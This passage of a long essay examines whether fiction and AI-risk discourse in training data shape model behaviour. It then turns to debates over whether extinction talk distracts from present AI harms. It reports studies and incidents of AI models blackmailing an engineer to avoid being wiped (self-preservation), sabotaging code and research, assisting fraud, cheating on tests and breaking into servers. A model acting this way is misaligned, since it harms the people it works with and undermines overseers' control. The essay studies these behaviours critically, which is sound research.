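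The company then trains the model further, in a stage called *post-training*, using sample conversations and rewards for good answers or completed tasks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises a theory called the persona selection model, which holds that pretraining teaches a model many characters and post-training brings out and refines one of them as the assistant. Post-training can weaken a bad habit by rewarding better conduct, or strengthen it by rewarding a deception that happens to work. In a situation that post-training didn't cover, the model may fall back on what it learned earlier about how AIs behave. Tice and colleagues call the harmful version of this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, a term from a March 2025 essay by Alex Turner.

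### Raising models on different texts

Tice and colleagues tested the idea by training models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion *tokens*, or word fragments. One model got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, as well as hostile machine characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For the rest, they added computer-written articles, lecture transcripts and story passages in which AIs behaved badly or well when the stakes were high.

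They then asked the models thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or make it loyal to the model's own values while hiding this from the testers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers when the prompt told the model that it was an AI.

| Text used in training | Before post-training | After post-training |
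|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 31% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs, only at the end | 74% | 48% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs, throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs, only at the end | 1% | 14% |

The filtered model provides the best evidence that existing discourse matters, because nobody wrote that discourse for the experiment. Removing it from the training data reduced misaligned answers from 45 to 31 percent. Ignorance alone doesn't explain the drop, since a model that was only guessing would give misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time. But the filter removed fiction, news and safety research together, so the result doesn't show that fiction caused the misaligned answers. Safety research may even be the more likely cause, because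 the questions came from writing about AI safety and describe the same dangers.

The documents about well-behaved AIs had the largest lasting effect. They also reduced misaligned answers from 40 to 6 percent on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents.

When the researchers spread the documents about badly behaved AIs throughout training, the model behaved slightly worse at first, but after post-training it gave fewer misaligned answers than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier for post-training to target. Yet similar documents did much more damage when they came only at the end of training, and some of that damage remained after post-training. These results don't support a simple rule that gloomy text makes AI systems behave badly, so it is too early to ask novelists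 to write more hopefully about AI.

Tice and colleagues also tested fiction on its own. They rewrote public-domain novels to include kind AIs, such as a loyal AI companion for Huckleberry Finn, but these stories helped much less than the targeted documents. One possible reason is that novels are mostly about scenery, plot and other characters. Another is that the targeted documents resembled the test questions, in which case the 9 percent figure is partly a result of training on material similar to the test.

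The experiment has other limits. The researchers could afford only one model of each kind, and they did not use *reinforcement learning*, a method of training by trial, error and reward that companies now rely on heavily. The models also only had to choose between A and B. Choosing the wrong letter is some evidence about a model's tendencies, but it is very different from deceiving someone.

### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

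In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed people in fictional test scenarios. In one test, the model had the goal of serving American interests and read a company's emails. The emails showed that an employee called Kyle was about to wipe the model and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe.

A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered three possibilities: that the company's safety training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, that the model had learned a bad lesson from its other training, or that the safety training had left gaps. They settled mainly on the gaps. Nearly all the safety examples were ordinary chats, whereas in the test the model was acting on its own with tools. They think it treated the prompt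 as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI to do in one. They write that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction.

Anthropic gave a simpler explanation on X, where it blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). That statement places the cause outside the company, whereas in the technical post Anthropic also blamed its own training. The company has an obvious interest in the shorter version, and readers who saw only that version would miss the cause that Anthropic could most easily have prevented.

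In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although it still misbehaved often when the AI was called Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good conduct partly to the character called Claude. It doesn't show where the model's underlying behavior came from.

The researchers also trained a model on fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Misbehaviour fell, even though the stories were not about blackmail. With a larger collection of such stories and other documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

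This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's conduct, but weaker evidence that other stories had made it worse, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause. Kutasov and colleagues got an even better result with conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, which reduced misbehaviour from 22 percent to about 1 percent across three tests without any stories about well-behaved AI. To show that science fiction caused the blackmail, Anthropic would have to pretrain a model without science fiction and see whether the blackmail went away.

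Stories that have nothing to do with AI may also change how a model behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9 percent of the rude conversations.

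In other experiments in *Story Imprinting*, models picked up habits more often from characters who resembled the assistant, such as helpful ones, than from dismissive ones. If pretraining works in the same way, the courteous HAL 9000 may be a worse influence than the Terminator. A treacherous secretary in an ordinary thriller may be as bad as either, since blackmail over an affair is a plot from stories about people. The fears in robot stories would then be a poor guide to which stories affect a model's behaviour.

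### How long does the lesson last?

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that lessons from such documents can be very fragile. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers choose crews for trading ships, and trained models on documents about dispatchers who either followed a fair-minded charter or maximized profit. They then gave the models practice examples in which fairness and profit led to the same choice.

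The researchers' largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, was trained on 190 million tokens of text about the charter. When the charter later conflicted with profit, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated the training but changed 164 of the 8,192 practice examples, or 2 percent, to favour profit over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In a different model, the charter documents had much less effect when the researchers replaced the practice examples with training by reward.

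The two sets of results are compatible, because Anthropic's rewards favoured good conduct, as its documents did, whereas the rewards in the shipping world were consistent with either motive. A small amount of later training may outweigh a great deal of earlier training on documents, which is a reason to doubt that old films have much influence on a model after a company has trained it heavily by reward. The doubt is only moderate, because a few hundred million tokens about imaginary ships are a poor substitute for a century of stories, and Baines and colleagues say that AI companies may use better methods than theirs.

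### Telling the explanations apart

A model might blackmail Kyle because it is imitating a character from a story, because rewards in training taught it to get results by any means, or because the testers made blackmail the obvious option. These causes can combine, but each leads to different predictions.

If the model is continuing a familiar story, it should blackmail less often when the testers present the same facts in a dull memo. If the instructions are the problem, removing the goal of serving American interests should reduce blackmail a lot, and changing the style should have little effect. The models' written reasoning gives some support to the second explanation. In one sample, the model wrote that it must prevent its removal because removal would stop it from serving that goal.

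If rewards are the cause, misconduct should increase during reinforcement learning and appear in tasks that don't resemble any story. Kutasov and colleagues reject this explanation for the blackmail, partly because misconduct fell as they gave their models more reinforcement learning. But they used only exercises that rewarded harmless behaviour. Their result is evidence against the idea that safety training taught the model to blackmail, but much weaker evidence about the effect of rewards for finishing software. Testing that effect would need a separate run. Reward remains the better explanation for the break-in at Hugging Face.

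Later failures also look less like film plots. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. No famous film about a computer has mislabelling as its subject. But fraud and sabotage are common in stories about people, so these cases count more against science fiction as the source than against stories in general.

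Researchers have also found that training a well-behaved model on a narrow kind of unsafe material can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect they call *emergent misalignment*. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about good AIs didn't protect a model against this.

The most direct test of the fiction theory would be to train several otherwise identical models, one without AI fiction, one without safety research, and one without stories of blackmail by humans. All would then get the same post-training and the same realistic tests. Each of Tice and colleagues' small models took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so the companies that build the largest models are best able to pay for this.

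### Is there an "algorithmic unconscious"?

Some scholars of culture reached a related idea without running training experiments. In *Algorithmic unconscious*, Luca Possati argues that psychoanalytic concepts can help explain AI, and that engineering alone cannot fully explain how AI systems behave. In Nautilus' *AI Is the Black Mirror*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AI to a mirror and warns that a reflection of a mind is not a mind. Together these ideas suggest an appealing theory that people put their anxieties into stories and AI systems act out those anxieties without anyone intending it.

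A culture's writing can influence how a model behaves, and experiments support the part of this claim that can be tested. People who know that writing well may therefore be able to predict some of a model's habits. For example, a literary scholar might have told Anthropic that a scenario in which an AI has a secret and a deadline resembles the plot of a thriller.

It is harder to show that society's *anxieties*, rather than the stories themselves, change how a model behaves. A model learns from text, and a writer who doesn't fear AI can still write a convincing robot uprising. Researchers could compare the effects of frightened and matter-of-fact accounts of the same events to see whether tone makes a difference. They could also train one model on Western fiction about robot monsters and another on Japanese fiction about friendlier machines, keeping the language and everything else the same.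 The mirror theory predicts that the first model would behave worse.

If "unconscious" means only that a model's behavior doesn't match its account of itself, there is evidence of that. The ship-dispatching model that had switched to profit still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think". Freud's unconscious, however, holds wishes that the mind keeps out of awareness because it finds them unacceptable. None of these experiments looked for anything like that, and a simpler explanation for the mismatches is that the model learned to talk from some examples and to act from others.

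The mirror comparison also leaves out developers, who decide what to add to the training data, what to filter out and what to reward. Tice and colleagues changed their models' behavior a great deal by adding a small share of other documents to the same web text. A company therefore can't excuse its product's behavior by pointing to the culture the product learned from.

### Why conduct learned from fiction is still conduct

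*Orga is not Mecha* traces warnings about superintelligent machines to fiction, and calls the anxiety irrational because fiction is not science. That is a fair criticism of someone who treats *The Terminator* as evidence. But a story can change a machine that learns from it, even if people can't learn anything about real machines from that story. Tracing the warnings to a story is therefore no longer enough to show that the story has no bearing on how AI systems behave, although this doesn't make the warnings true.

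If the model can send email, Kyle gets the same blackmail threat whether the model is following a script or pursuing goals of its own. The Next Web (2026) describes script-following as possibly the simplest explanation, since a model that predicts the next words of a familiar story is less mysterious than one with its own goals. That may well be the right mechanism, but it isn't a reason to play down the blackmail.

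The mechanism does affect what a developer should expect and do. If the model is playing a part, reminding it that the situation is real might stop the misconduct, although this did not work on Claude Mythos 5 in the British replays. A developer should also expect misconduct mostly in situations that resemble a story. This is only partly reassuring, because real offices also have affairs, rivalries and sudden dismissals, and companies are giving AI systems access to the email in which people discuss them.

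## Does either side crowd out the other's questions?

People who disagree about AI often accuse each other of changing the subject. Critics of the industry say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and surveillance. Luccioni and LaCroix made this charge against the leaders of AI companies. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* called stories about existential risk "not constructive", which the philosopher Huw Price disputed in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). Many people who worry about catastrophe make the opposite charge, that cultural and political readings let critics avoid the evidence about what AI systems can do. Researchers can check both charges because they concern where people put their attention, but they have checked the first much more directly.

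### Do headlines about extinction distract readers?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first charge on the public in three online experiments in 2024. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the style stayed constant.

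Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, or how much impact they would have. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who had just read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how far their ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating | Scale | First test | Repeat in June |
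|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (May), just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (May), not significant | +0.07, not significant |

Most of these results go against the charge. In February, reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm. The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, enough that a few would look significant by luck, so they adjusted for this. After the adjustment, the May drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June study did not find it again. A rough calculation from the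 published figures suggests that the June result is compatible with effects from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large effect on ordinary readers therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

The ratings are also a weak test of distraction because a person can give every harm a ten, while newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. In the first two studies, participants also ranked outcomes and could sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but the article's test of distraction uses the ratings. Participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for years.

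In its review of the dispute, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the participants in the experiments were not editors, legislators or grant-makers. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, and concludes that the effect on institutions, funding and regulators is still an open question.

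In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that people who talk about distant dangers don't automatically become less alert to current ones. The article's title is bolder, and a LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further still, saying that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The claim is probably false for people who read five headlines, but the experiments can't show whether it holds for a parliament.

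### Money and laws

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at institutions. They took the distraction argument from opinion pieces and interviews and wrote it out as premises. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
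3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from today's harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They accept that funding for generative AI nearly octupled in a year, to $25.2 billion, but think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. They also accept that executives are prominent in policy debates. But tobacco and energy executives were prominent too, and they usually played down the dangers of their products. They also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the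 largest models.

The California example shows that a government can deal with both kinds of risk, though legislators might have spent the time they gave to the vetoed bill on something else. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be some distraction. For example, a developer who is worried about bias might pay to clean up the training data, while one who fears losing control of a future system might consider this useless. That conflict may be milder than they suppose, since Tice and colleagues later found that filtering the training text could also reduce misaligned answers.

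Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. This is a reason to check the paper's reasoning, and one step looks weak. Swoboda and colleagues sometimes treat the lack of evidence that talk of extinction *caused* an effect as nearly a refutation, even though hardly anyone had looked for such evidence.

They also cite search trends and continued funding for organisations that work on AI ethics, and grant records from 2023 support the claim about funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru,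 rose by about two-thirds. That November, ten American philanthropies announced they would spend more than $200 million to address AI's current harms.

These figures rule out the worst prediction, that the ethics organisations would lose their funding at once. They can't show what would have happened without the extinction statement. ChatGPT had increased interest in every subject connected with AI, and the ethics organisations might have received even more money if funders had not also been hearing about extinction.

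Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, describe how distraction could work inside institutions. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live. The result will outweigh any harm to people alive now, however well documented, so a funder who reasons this way will always put extinction first. A survey of newspaper readers would not detect this effect.

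This is a good criticism of funders who do reason like that. But many people who fear extinction from AI don't need future generations to make their case. Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years, so most of the people at risk are already alive.

Müller and Spielkamp report that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. One of its fellowships also placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about extinction had money and access. To show that the money was diverted from other questions about AI, Müller and Spielkamp would need to know where it would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy also funded global health and animal welfare, so the money might have gone to malaria nets rather than other work on AI. The four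 senators held nine forums on AI in 2023. One was about doomsday scenarios, and others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

### Eighty-one papers from two indexes

A strong study by critics helps test the second charge, that interpretation takes the place of evidence. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic papers about existential risk from AI to find the unstated assumptions that make such futures sound plausible. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of scholarly literature, for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 papers and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that were not mainly about existential risk. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81.

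Many of the papers that Bareis and colleagues read measured AI by whether it could beat human beings, and a considerable proportion linked the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy. Estimates of probability were very common. One paper suggested that a certain kind of AI system could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 percent, a precise figure for an event that has never happened. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, electricity, money and politics that AI depends on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures these papers describe are closer to "wishful worries", or problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise.

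They used only two indexes because blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, and they expected journals that had passed the indexes' checks to contain better arguments. This is fair to the other side in one respect, since finding bad arguments in reviewed journals shows more than finding them on a blog.

But their expectation was doubtful in this field. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conferences of its own and that researchers often publish their latest work as preprints and blog posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection, for a total of 1,780 safety papers.

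In Scientific American in 2023, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna gave a reason for leaving such work out. They argued that too many AI publications come from corporate laboratories or industry-funded groups, and that many of these can't be reproduced, omit details as trade secrets and use tests that don't measure what they are supposed to. Some of this is still true. METR, for example, had only limited access to OpenAI's transcripts. A reviewer could analyse company reports separately and check whether including them changes the conclusions. AISI's reports, which don't come from a company, would also stay in the review. Peer review didn't guarantee quality either, since Bareis and colleagues found what they call "almost messianic" confidence in peer-reviewed papers.

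Their other filter, which admits only papers mainly about existential risk, may matter more than the indexes. It would exclude a paper that measures how often a model cheats on a test but never mentions extinction, even though that paper is evidence about one step in the argument for existential risk. A reviewer of fears about climate change would also find a lot of speculation if they read only papers about the collapse of civilisation and none that measured temperatures.

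Including preprints and laboratory reports would probably have changed some of the findings. Sentience would have looked less important, because testers mostly count actions, such as submitting malicious code, without asking what the model feels. The neglect of chips and electricity would also have looked less widespread. *Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner put online in June 2024, discusses power supply, chip production and rivalry with China at length. The complaint about probabilities would still have applied, because probabilities are very common in blogs about AI risk.

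Bareis and colleagues admit that the two indexes don't cover all scientific views, but the missing views they mention are those of critics. Their description of the 81 papers is still useful. The problem is that they also use the papers to draw conclusions about the future. Even if the papers argue badly that AI is dangerous, the danger could still be real, and someone would still have to examine the AI systems to find out.

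They do argue that inspection is of limited use here, because the futures in question "can neither be proven or disproven" and people can only judge how plausible those futures are. In their view, the uncertainty is so great that no argument can narrow the possible futures down to a manageable number. They started with this idea, which comes from technology assessment, a field that studies the consequences of inventions in advance. They did not derive it from the papers they read.

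The claim is right about the final outcome, since nobody can run an experiment on human extinction or prove that it will never happen. But evidence can still show that a future is more or less likely. Bareis and colleagues rely on this when they praise the philosopher David Thorstad for arguing that runaway growth in machine intelligence is unlikely because hardware is improving more slowly and research is becoming less productive. By the same reasoning, accelerating progress would be evidence that such growth is more likely. They also ask people who speculate about AI to connect their speculations to empirical facts, and tests of AI systems are a good way to do that.

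They also make a mistake that suggests they see everyone who expects powerful AI as a single group. They write that ties between Vice President JD Vance and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move concern about existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, but Andreessen has campaigned against that concern. His 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* lists "existential risk" among the ideas he says have demoralised society.

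### Fear as a lack of education

Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, treat fear of AI mainly as a perception to be reduced. They believe that people who know little about AI and see frightening media stories are most likely to fear a takeover, and they recommend more education. They describe the response that led almost 34,000 people to sign the 2023 pause letter as "mass hysteria".

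Unlike many people who explain fear of AI, they first consider how large the danger is. They cite forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, 0.38 percent from forecasters with an excellent record and 3 percent from AI experts, and conclude that the threat is low. But a 3 percent chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 240 million lives, so a reader could accept their figures and still be very worried.

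The same figures fit badly with the idea that ignorance causes the fear. The AI experts presumably knew the most about AI, and their estimate was about eight times as high as the forecasters'. Hilliard and colleagues offer better support for the idea with their evidence that people who use AI regularly are more optimistic about it. But familiarity may reassure people, or optimists may be keener to try the tools. Someone can also like today's chatbots and still fear later systems.

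Besides offering reassurance, the paper recommends audits and monitoring, which could reduce the danger as well as the fear. Two of the three authors worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells tools for managing AI risk, so they had a commercial interest in that recommendation, but it is still sensible.

### The left and "autocomplete"

The second charge became a public quarrel in February 2026, when Transformer published *The left is missing out on AI* by the writer Dan Kagan-Kans. He argued that left-wing intellectuals had decided AI was something to hate, mock and ignore. He quoted *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, which had all described chatbots as machines that predict words or rearrange old text. The novelist Cory Doctorow had called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine".

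Kagan-Kans compared this with the way conservatives used to dismiss climate change. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere, which sounds too little to matter to someone who doesn't know how well it absorbs heat. He argued that "It only predicts the next word" is similar because it describes a mechanism but leaves open what the mechanism can do. This is a good argument, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers were also built on language models.

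He traced the autocomplete view to Bender, who has argued that a system trained only on text "cannot in principle" learn meaning. He noted that "in principle" means no improvement in the systems could change her conclusion. Her argument is a serious position in the philosophy of language, and it is about the machines, so it isn't a culturalist reading. It becomes a way of avoiding evidence only when someone uses it to decide what AI systems can do, since a system could steal a password without understanding the word.

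Kagan-Kans's better example of displacement is the belief that AI is a con, which attributes the excitement to the greed of the people selling it. In the autumn of 2025, *n+1* said that improvement was already slowing and predicted that it would stall and the bubble would burst. Within weeks, companies released three stronger models. The magazine's editors could not have foreseen this from an account of why investors are excited.

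His own evidence has gaps. He chose the quotations and did not count how many articles in these magazines made the same argument, and he acknowledged important exceptions such as Bernie Sanders. A historian who commented under the essay said that scholars in the humanities were mostly worried about students using chatbots to do their work, which implies that chatbots can do at least some of it.

Kagan-Kans also offered a social explanation for the sceptics' views, which was that the researchers most optimistic about AI had left universities for companies and that peer review was too slow to keep up. Bareis and colleagues' review illustrates the delay, since it was published sixteen months after their search. But the optimists' departure could just as easily have made companies too confident as universities too doubtful, and Kagan-Kans admitted that it had probably done both.

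The replies mostly addressed whether the left has ignored AI, not whether the autocomplete view is correct. In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* (2026), the technology writer Brian Merchant pointed to polls in which Americans were more worried than enthusiastic about AI, to successful campaigns against data centres, and to the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. These are good reasons to reject the claim that the left has ignored the subject, but a movement can win votes with a mistaken idea of the technology. Merchant also wondered whether the accusation came from a wish to change the terms of the debate, which would be the kind of cultural reading that the accusers complain about.

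Gita Jackson replied more angrily in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited* (2026). Jackson's criticism of AI begins with the question "who benefits from this?", and the answer so far is mainly the people making money from it. That question is about power, and asking it doesn't require testing a model. But Jackson also wrote that generative AI frequently fails to count the letter R in "strawberry", and took this as a sign that it can't reason. Anyone can check the claim about counting, which is now dated. Many models failed in 2024, partly because they process text in chunks rather than letter by letter, but models trained to work through problems step by step usually get it right.

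In *The left need sharper AI politics* (2026), the columnist Ross Douthat made a conservative version of the charge, complaining that progressives call AI useless and then warn that fascists and plutocrats will use it to oppress the world. These two beliefs conflict only if the feared oppression requires AI to work well, and it may not. A government could use a bad program to decide who receives benefits, and the program would do harm because it was bad.

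Catherine Bracy, who leads a coalition of more than forty left-leaning groups in California, mostly sided with the critics. But in *The Critics are Right* (2026), she says that for political purposes it "doesn't really matter" whether AI is as powerful as people say, because it is already changing society. She is right about many laws. A rule that employers must tell applicants when software has rejected them makes sense however capable the software is. But her argument fails for other laws, because a government deciding whether a company may release a model needs to know what the model can do.

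Bracy also described a conference attended by religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents whose children had died or suffered harm after using AI. The participants agreed on a joint declaration about AI. The Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter critics often cite as an example of distraction, hosted the conference. One meeting proves little, but in this case an organisation known for warning about extinction helped people who wanted to talk about present harms.

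### What evidence would show displacement?

Rising totals don't show whether extinction crowds out other subjects. If a newspaper ran ten stories about AI a month in 2022, eight of them on bias, and forty a month in 2023, twelve of them on bias, its coverage of bias would have risen by half while the share fell from 80 to 30 percent. To find out whether extinction stories displaced stories about bias, a researcher would need to compare it with a similar newspaper that ran few extinction stories. Studies of committee hearings and grants would need the same kind of comparison.

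The second charge applies only to a text that explains the fear, draws a conclusion about how dangerous AI is, and offers no tests, incidents or technical arguments to support that conclusion. A historian of *R.U.R.* who never mentions AISI isn't displacing evidence, because the subject doesn't require it. Citation patterns could help identify texts that do displace evidence. If writers who explain the fear cite fewer tests than equally sceptical writers who don't explain it, the explanation may be taking the place of the tests. Researchers could also check whether writers who explain the fear began to cite incident reports after the summer of 2026.

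Nobody seems to have made that comparison, though two large studies come close. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score about 3,500 papers on AI safety and AI ethics on how much each addressed the other field's concerns and combined them with its own. They classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Another 72 papers acknowledged the other field without really addressing its concerns, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 were confrontational. Ethics papers were more likely to be confrontational, and safety papers were more likely to try to connect the two fields.

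The 95.4 percent figure mostly reflects specialisation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a *deliberate* refusal to deal with the disagreement, but their scores can show only that a paper didn't deal with it. A paper on racial bias in face recognition may ignore rogue agents because they are irrelevant to it. The 32 confrontational papers are more likely to crowd out the other side's questions, but they make up less than 1 percent of the total. However, the ethics papers came from two academic conferences, and many culturalist readings appear in magazines, books and humanities journals.

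Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. However, 51 percent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had published work that matched both the safety and the ethics keywords, which suggests the fields are less divided.

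Roytburg and Miller decided against using citations because they are a noisy sign of influence, and people cite work for many reasons, including to attack it. That was sensible for a study of collaboration. But people can read and use the work of researchers they would never write a paper with, so co-authorship can't show whether critics ignore the evidence.

An experiment could test the second charge on readers, as Hoes and Gilardi tested the first. Some people would read an essay that explains fear of AI as projection or marketing, and others would read an equally long essay on the history of computing. The researchers would then ask everyone how dangerous they thought AI was and let them choose between AISI's incident report and an article on another subject. If the first group chose the incident report less often, the essay would have put them off the evidence. A lower estimate of the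 danger would not show this by itself, because readers who had relied on other people's fear as evidence would be right to lower their estimate a little.

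## How can discourse be studied without prejudging the technology?

Scholars who explain fears of AI could avoid displacing evidence about AI systems by keeping their conclusions about people separate from their conclusions about machines. Sociologists of science have had a rule for doing this since the 1970s. Researchers have also studied what people say about AI in several ways that don't require examining any AI system. These methods work well for questions about people, but some of the studies also make brief claims about the machines, which their material can't support.

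### Equal curiosity

In the 1960s the University of Edinburgh hired a philosopher, a sociologist and a historian to teach scientists about science and society. The philosopher, David Bloor, called their approach the *Strong Programme* and set out its rules in a 1976 book. *SOCI 325*, the notes for a university course, quotes the four rules. An explanation of a belief should identify what caused it. It should be impartial about whether the belief is true. It should use the same types of cause for true and false beliefs, which is called the *symmetry principle*. Sociologists should also be able to explain their own beliefs in the same way.

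Under Bloor's symmetry principle, a historian asks the same questions about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will cause extinction, as about an engineer who is calm about it. These include who trained them, who pays them, whom they talk to and what evidence they have read. This corrects the common habit of deciding who is right before starting. Otherwise, a historian who thinks the fear is silly may explain Yudkowsky's alarm by a longing for religion, and the engineer's calm by knowledge of computers. Beth Singler could similarly record how Roko's Basilisk frightened people without deciding whether a superintelligence was coming.

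In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), Bloor said that symmetry means "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, which presupposes that some beliefs are true and others false. He said that the many readers who took him to mean that all beliefs are equally good had misread him. He also rejected the idea that evidence has no influence on scientists. His 1976 rules allow for causes other than social ones, so a sociologist who explains why METR's investigators believe that AI agents attacked Hugging Face can include the transcripts they read among the causes.

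Another sociologist of science, Harry Collins, wanted analysts to leave the material world out of their explanations. He compared scientists to people who see pictures in a fire, and thought the world should play no bigger part in explaining what scientists believe than the fire does in explaining what those people see. Bloor disagreed. A study of the Hugging Face break-in that followed Collins's approach could still be useful, for example in explaining why the word "rogue" caught on. But its author would have ignored the server logs on principle, and so could not then say that they contain nothing alarming.

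The principle still confuses people, including Nerlich (2021), who has written about science and language for many years but admitted that she had never quite understood it. One comment she was trying to make sense of gave a stricter version of the rule of impartiality than Bloor's, that sociologists "cannot judge scientific knowledge, only explain it". Anyone who accepts that version can no longer call a fear unfounded.

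Bloor's own version can't support that verdict either. If the same types of cause explain both true and false beliefs, finding such a cause doesn't show whether a belief is true. A symmetrical explanation of why some engineers are calm therefore can't show that they are wrong.

Some philosophers object that the principle makes certain explanations worse. In 1999 engineers sharply lowered their estimate of how many computer chips would fail at the new year, and the obvious explanation is that they had tested more chips and found few faults. Bloor could reply that testing causes beliefs whether the tests are good or bad. That seems right, but a historian explaining why the new estimate held up in January 2000 would also have to say that it was roughly correct.

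### Latour's second thoughts

Bruno Latour, a French scholar who helped to found the social study of science, later asked whether he had been wrong to do so. He raised the question in a 2003 lecture at Stanford, which became *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (Latour, 2004). According to *The philosophy of Bruno Latour part II* (2011), he feared that conspiracy theorists and people who deny global warming had adopted the methods of critique. One of his examples was a Republican strategist who advised politicians to stress the lack of scientific certainty about the climate, which Latour himself had spent years drawing attention to for different reasons.

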